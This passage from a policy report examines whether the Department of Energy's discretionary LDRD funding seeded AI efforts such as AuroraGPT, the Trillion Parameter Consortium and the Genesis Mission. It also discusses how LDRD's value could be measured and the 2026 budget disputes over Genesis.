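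The team planned a series of models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It would train them on general text, computer code and scientific data, then adapt them to follow instructions and test them on scientific tasks. For one model, the team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 by resizing its internal layers to suit Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. It also cut a data-preparation step from about an hour to two minutes.

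The team finished training that model on 2 trillion tokens, according to a case study by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. That was far fewer than companies had used for GPT-4 or Llama 3. The case study does not give the finished model's size, so it is unclear how close the team had come to 400 billion parameters.

It is also unclear who paid the staff. The project ran on DOE supercomputers, but neither description gives a source of money for the researchers. AuroraGPT does not appear by name among those 119 Argonne LDRD projects, and neither Stevens nor Foster led any of them. The list therefore shows no LDRD support, but it covers only completed projects, so an ongoing one would not appear. The acknowledgments in the team's scientific papers would be the best place to check.

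The Trillion Parameter Consortium grew out of the same interest in very large scientific models. Argonne announced it in November 2023, with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, as the other founding organizations. Members share data, training methods and ways to test models' scientific skills. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility said that training a leading trillion-parameter model would take months of dedicated time on an exascale computer, which few institutions could manage alone.

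BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025) reports that the consortium had 82 member organizations and more than 1,200 participants by March 2025. The trillion parameters in its name were a goal for its members' projects, and neither account reports a finished model of that size. Stevens sat on its executive committee, and Charlie Catlett of Argonne was its executive director. LDRD might have paid for some of the staff time spent starting the consortium, but the announcement identifies no funder, and no evidence of LDRD support was found.

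### Livermore and the money behind Genesis

The NNSA laboratories spend most of the department's LDRD money, so they ought to be good places to look for links between LDRD and the department's AI programs. Livermore leads 10 Genesis projects and contributes to 19 others, according to DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore Lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026). Laboratory director Kim Budil attributed the selections to Livermore's ability to combine AI, advanced computing and experimental science.

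Some of Livermore's LDRD projects may have helped build that ability. To document this, someone would have to compare the investigators and aims of the 10 Genesis projects with those of LDRD projects from 2025 and earlier. Without that comparison, the Livermore case has evidence only from the program side and cannot be graded.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a more general claim when it reviewed the Genesis Mission in mid-2026. By then DOE had closed a call for $294 million in awards, on top of the first $320 million. The institute wrote that most of this came from regular appropriations, "with ongoing efforts previously funded by the Office of Science", or "out of Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds". This could mean either that LDRD used to pay for some of the work Genesis has taken over, or that some Genesis money now comes from LDRD.

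The first reading is consistent with the rules. Oak Ridge could have used LDRD to develop software for a self-driving chemistry laboratory, finished that project in 2025, and then won a Genesis award to connect the laboratory to others. That would be seeding as defined here. The first reading also fits the institute's observation that the Genesis challenges draw largely on existing research at the laboratories, but the institute does not name a project or say how much of the work had LDRD support.

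If LDRD is paying for Genesis work now, it is subject to the Department of Energy's ban on supplementing funded tasks, which was already in the department's 2006 order. If a Genesis award gave the chemistry laboratory $3 million, Oak Ridge could not add $500,000 of LDRD to the same task. It could use LDRD for a separate project on, say, how robots recover from spills, as long as that project could reach its goals without Genesis money. People might loosely call both projects Genesis work.

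Genesis also relies heavily on partnerships with companies. But the exception for cooperative agreements in the current Department of Energy (DOE) order only lets outside money help complete an LDRD project. It does not cover using LDRD money to add to a task that DOE already funds.

Records that identify the funding for Genesis work indicate that it came from program money. The Department of Energy's slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) has the heading "SC-Funded Teams", where SC is the Office of Science. Two Office of Science programs, ASCR and Biological and Environmental Research, support OPAL, although Berkeley Lab describes OPAL's work on biology models as a Genesis "seed project", which might suggest LDRD. The Institute for Progress says that a 2025 budget law provided $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for NNSA, part of which went to Genesis.

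The first reading therefore seems more likely. LDRD plausibly supported some Genesis work at an earlier stage, especially at Oak Ridge, but the institute's sentence is too vague to confirm it. The records reviewed here show no current LDRD spending on tasks that Genesis also funds, and such spending would generally break DOE's rules.

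## Does discretionary funding build capability early?

Oak Ridge's 2024 awards are the best-documented case of LDRD work leading into a DOE program, but one laboratory's successes cannot show that discretionary funding usually works this way. Defenders of LDRD can also make a general argument:

1. DOE programs mostly pay for needs that officials have already recognized.
2. Laboratory scientists often see a new opening before those officials do.
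3. LDRD lets a laboratory pursue the opening without waiting for Congress to appropriate money.
4. The staff and tools that come out of this work make later programs possible.

The Department of Energy gives a more modest rationale, which is that discretionary research helps the laboratories keep good scientists and preserves their "ability to respond immediately to developments at the cutting edge". In this rationale, the department does not promise that the research will grow into programs.

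### Who recognized AI first

LDRD had a fairly small gap to fill because officials were not slow to see the value of machine learning. The DOE Office of Science's web page on ASCR's work, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dates the department's investment in AI to the early 1960s, about thirty years before LDRD got its name. Laboratories already had some discretionary money then, and it may have paid for part of this work. ASCR's list of workshop reports includes one on machine learning for extreme-scale computing from December 2015 and one on scientific machine learning from February 2019, five months before the first town hall. The page also lists 15 funding calls on AI and related methods from fiscal 2019 to 2024, five of them in 2020.

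Program offices pay for exploratory work too. Three of those 15 calls came under EXPRESS, which funds exploratory research for extreme-scale science. ASCR's computing center at Argonne also runs a testbed where scientists can try AI processors from companies such as Cerebras and Groq.

A defender of LDRD could answer that somebody had to supply the ideas for the workshops, and that laboratory scientists may have learned about AI using LDRD money. Funding calls also depend on earlier research to identify their subjects. For example, ASCR's 2019 call on uncertainty in machine learning made sense only because researchers had already tried machine learning on scientific problems and found they could not tell how far to trust the results.

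Foundation models reached program funding later. Judging by the titles of ASCR's calls, none covered these models until fiscal 2024. By then, companies had built the leading language models, and the Institute for Progress says that industry has also led in developing AI models for science. Godoy recalls that many laboratory colleagues took up language models shortly after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with the laboratories following industry. LDRD may have helped the laboratories catch up before a program existed, but companies saw the opportunity first.

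The laboratories have a better claim to having built capability early in autonomous experiments. The institute credits Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge with pioneering self-driving laboratories for materials science, a field in which startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised a lot of money. But Oak Ridge's INTERSECT initiative began two years after the town-hall report described self-driving laboratories, so it followed an idea already in the national laboratories' plans. Earlier LDRD projects may have shaped that report.

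### Acting before Congress does

The claim about speed is better supported. The White House sent Congress its fiscal 2027 budget request in April 2026. On November 23, more than seven weeks into the fiscal year, Congress still had not passed the appropriations, and DOE was running on a temporary extension that would expire on December 11 (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). FASST never got its own appropriation. A laboratory director with LDRD money does not need to wait for a new budget line, because LDRD is funded by a charge on work that sponsors are already paying for.

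A small discretionary project is a reasonable way to investigate a claim too speculative for a national program, as an example from outside AI shows. In July 2023 a group in South Korea announced that LK-99, a lead compound doped with copper, was a superconductor at room temperature. Other groups soon concluded that it was not. Oak Ridge later used a small LDRD project to study whether, and why, LK-99 strongly repelled magnetic fields, a property called diamagnetism.

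DOE headquarters can also move fast when it uses money it already has. It announced the first Genesis funding a month after the executive order, and most of that money came from regular appropriations. So LDRD is faster than a new appropriation, but not necessarily faster than a program office willing to redirect its budget.

Early LDRD spending can also be misleading, because a project that anticipates a funding call did not create the program behind it. Oak Ridge chooses LDRD initiatives partly to fit "emerging sponsor needs", and Argonne's Swift track aims at particular funding calls. DOE still benefits from such projects, since the teams can begin program awards with working software and some results.

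### Measuring what LDRD adds

To show that LDRD made a later program possible, an evaluator would need to estimate what would have happened without it. The measures laboratories commonly use, such as publications, patents, prizes and postdoctoral hires, do not provide this. A postdoctoral researcher who joins Argonne on an LDRD project and later works on a DOE foundation model would count as a success, even though Argonne might have hired the same person on program money. Laboratories also tend to give LDRD funds to people with good ideas and good records, who would probably have done better than average anyway.

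Publicity also biases the evidence, because a laboratory has more reason to announce an LDRD project that led to a large award than one that led to nothing. Even if ten of the 2,648 projects in fiscal 2025 led to well-known programs, those ten would be weak evidence about the typical project. A high failure rate would not show that LDRD was wasteful either, because exploratory research is supposed to fail fairly often. An evaluator would have to weigh the value of the few successes against the cost of all the projects.

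A 1996 law requires an annual report that would "permit an assessment" of how far LDRD supports DOE's national security mission. The department responds with costs, financial certifications and a list of projects. It also compares what defense, non-defense and homeland security customers paid in with the amount spent on LDRD projects relevant to each group. This test is lenient because one project can be relevant to all three groups, so a general-purpose AI tool could help a laboratory pass for all of them. The comparison has no control group and was not meant to show whether LDRD led to later programs.

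In its 2015 report, *Securing America's Future*, a commission that Congress created to review the national laboratories endorsed LDRD and recommended that laboratories be free to spend a full 6% on it, not counting overhead. The commission relied on visits, interviews and its members' experience, and did not compare similar research groups with and without the money. Its endorsement still deserves some weight because the members looked at the laboratories as a whole and had no LDRD projects to defend.

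A more convincing study could compare teams whose LDRD proposals a laboratory ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff. These teams should be similar, so an evaluator could follow both groups for five years and count their program awards, software and staff. If the funded teams did much better, LDRD would deserve a good part of the credit. The laboratories would have to keep and share records of the proposals they rejected.

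DOE also has a weak natural experiment. Congress first gave the National Energy Technology Laboratory LDRD authority in a law passed at the end of 2020, and the laboratory incurred its first LDRD costs in fiscal 2022. An evaluator could compare the laboratory's success in winning AI awards before and after the change. But ChatGPT appeared soon afterward and altered the demand for AI research everywhere. The laboratory's LDRD program is also tiny, at $3.12 million and 33 projects in 2025, so even a real effect might be too small to detect.

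### The charge on sponsors

Even if LDRD builds capability early, sponsors can object that they never agreed to pay for it. An agency that hires Sandia to test a sensor has no say in which LDRD projects its money supports. Applying each laboratory's LDRD rate to its work for sponsors outside DOE suggests that these sponsors contributed roughly $174 million in fiscal 2025, or 17% of all LDRD. Sandia accounts for about $77 million of that.

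Congress has responded to this objection by attaching conditions to the charge. When Congress raised the ceiling for fiscal 2001, appropriators asked for a financial account of LDRD spending at each laboratory. In the report on the 2002 spending bill, they wanted DOE to tell other agencies that some of their money would go to LDRD, and to affirm that the research benefited those agencies. The 2002 law that created the Department of Homeland Security required any LDRD that the department paid for to benefit its missions. The House committee called the charge a "tax" soon afterward.

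Defenders answer that every sponsor uses capabilities that others paid for. The agency testing its sensor uses Sandia's staff, instruments and software, some of which came out of earlier LDRD projects. If each sponsor paid only for its own task, nobody would pay to develop the skills needed for the next one. This is a good reason to have a common charge, but it does not help Congress choose between a rate of 2% and one of 6%.

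DOE also points out that sponsors know about the charge. Each proposal to another federal agency must state how much LDRD the project will fund, and an agency that pays for the work thereby acknowledges that LDRD benefits it. Disclosure answers the complaint that the charge is hidden, but the acknowledgment is much weaker evidence that sponsors approve, because an agency that needs Sandia's expertise has to accept the charge to get it.

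Since 2009, Congress has let DOE's nuclear weapons plants use up to 4% of their funding for a program similar to LDRD. The plants spent $114 million on it in fiscal 2025, partly to recruit and keep engineers. Since 2023, DOE has had to explain how the plants will use the program more. Congress has also set a minimum for LDRD at the three weapons laboratories. Lawmakers seem to have concluded that discretionary research is worth paying for at nuclear weapons sites, although they acted without the kind of controlled evidence described above.

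### Central direction and the 2026 dispute

The main alternative to LDRD is for DOE headquarters to choose the goals and assign money to them, as it does in the Genesis Mission. In 2026 the mission led to a dispute much like the one over LDRD, as researchers feared that their budgets were funding work others had chosen.

In March the Office of Science announced that it would merge its high energy physics and nuclear physics programs. In *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*, Cho (2026) reported for *Science* that all the physicists interviewed expected their programs to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis. Some also attributed the merger to a more practical cause, DOE's loss of many of its staff. One longtime observer had told Cho "We can't abandon the rest of science" after an earlier reorganization in November 2025.

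The president's fiscal 2027 request gave the physicists good reason to worry. It would have raised total funding for the offices under DOE's under secretary for science by $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. But the Office of Science, which is part of that total, would have lost $1.101 billion, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The request also included $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support Genesis, so the cuts to the Office of Science would have offset most of the new office's budget. The American Institute of Physics reported a proposed cut of 1% for ASCR but 76% for the modeling of Earth and environmental systems, with the remaining modeling work focused partly on AI and Genesis.

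Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft released in November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reported. House appropriators supported the mission but wanted more detail on its costs (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*).

It is harder to establish whether DOE had already moved research money to Genesis within budgets that Congress had approved. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and head of the mission, disputed reports of this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. At a House hearing in December 2025, Gil had called the work of DOE's new offices "complementary" to basic research and denied any tension between the two. In his view, past success in basic science had created the opportunity. Gil also told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited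 by funding" and that DOE had to make the case for more. New money would ease the conflict, but Congress had not yet provided it.

The available budget figures are inconclusive. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which lobbies for the Office of Science's budget, said in December that funding for core research had fallen by 8.4% over two fiscal years. Most or all of that decline came before Genesis, which had only just begun. But the coalition warned of further cuts in 2026, depending on how DOE distributed its money for AI and quantum research.

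Congress gave nuclear physics a record $866 million for fiscal 2026, up 5%, yet *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a Division of Nuclear Physics campaign, told Congress of the community's concern over research funding. Research gets only 24% of the nuclear physics budget, and construction takes another 20% (Stephenson 2026, *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*). A shortage of research grants could therefore come from the cost of building and running large machines as well as from Genesis.

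Part of the disagreement may be about which work is labeled Genesis. The Institute for Progress found that Genesis includes ongoing efforts that the Office of Science already funded. If a team keeps its old grant and DOE now counts the work as Genesis, no one loses money, but a nuclear physics team does if DOE lets its grant lapse to fund an AI project. Telling these cases apart would require DOE to publish what each program spent on research before and after Genesis began, along with the earlier funding source of each Genesis award.

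Central direction has advantages for AI. A laboratory cannot use LDRD to buy a leading supercomputer, and a small team cannot make 17 laboratories store their data in compatible formats. Congress also gets a clearer choice, because it could refuse a $1.2 billion request for an AI office, whereas it sets a ceiling for LDRD and leaves the choice of projects to the laboratories. But a central program can lose focus too. The institute thought the mission's 26 challenges were too many and advised DOE to pick a handful. Genesis then expanded to more agencies and goals, as the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* pointed out.

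LDRD is better suited to work whose use is not yet known. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, and Google DeepMind later used that data to train its protein-structure model, AlphaFold. The collection's founders could not have been planning for AlphaFold, whether or not their funding was discretionary. The Institute for Progress therefore urged DOE to keep funding ideas that "bubble up" from the laboratories and universities instead of putting everything into Genesis. The laboratories still have substantial money for such ideas. Their LDRD spending in fiscal 2025 was more than twice what the Senate draft would allow for Genesis, although it had to cover every field they work in.
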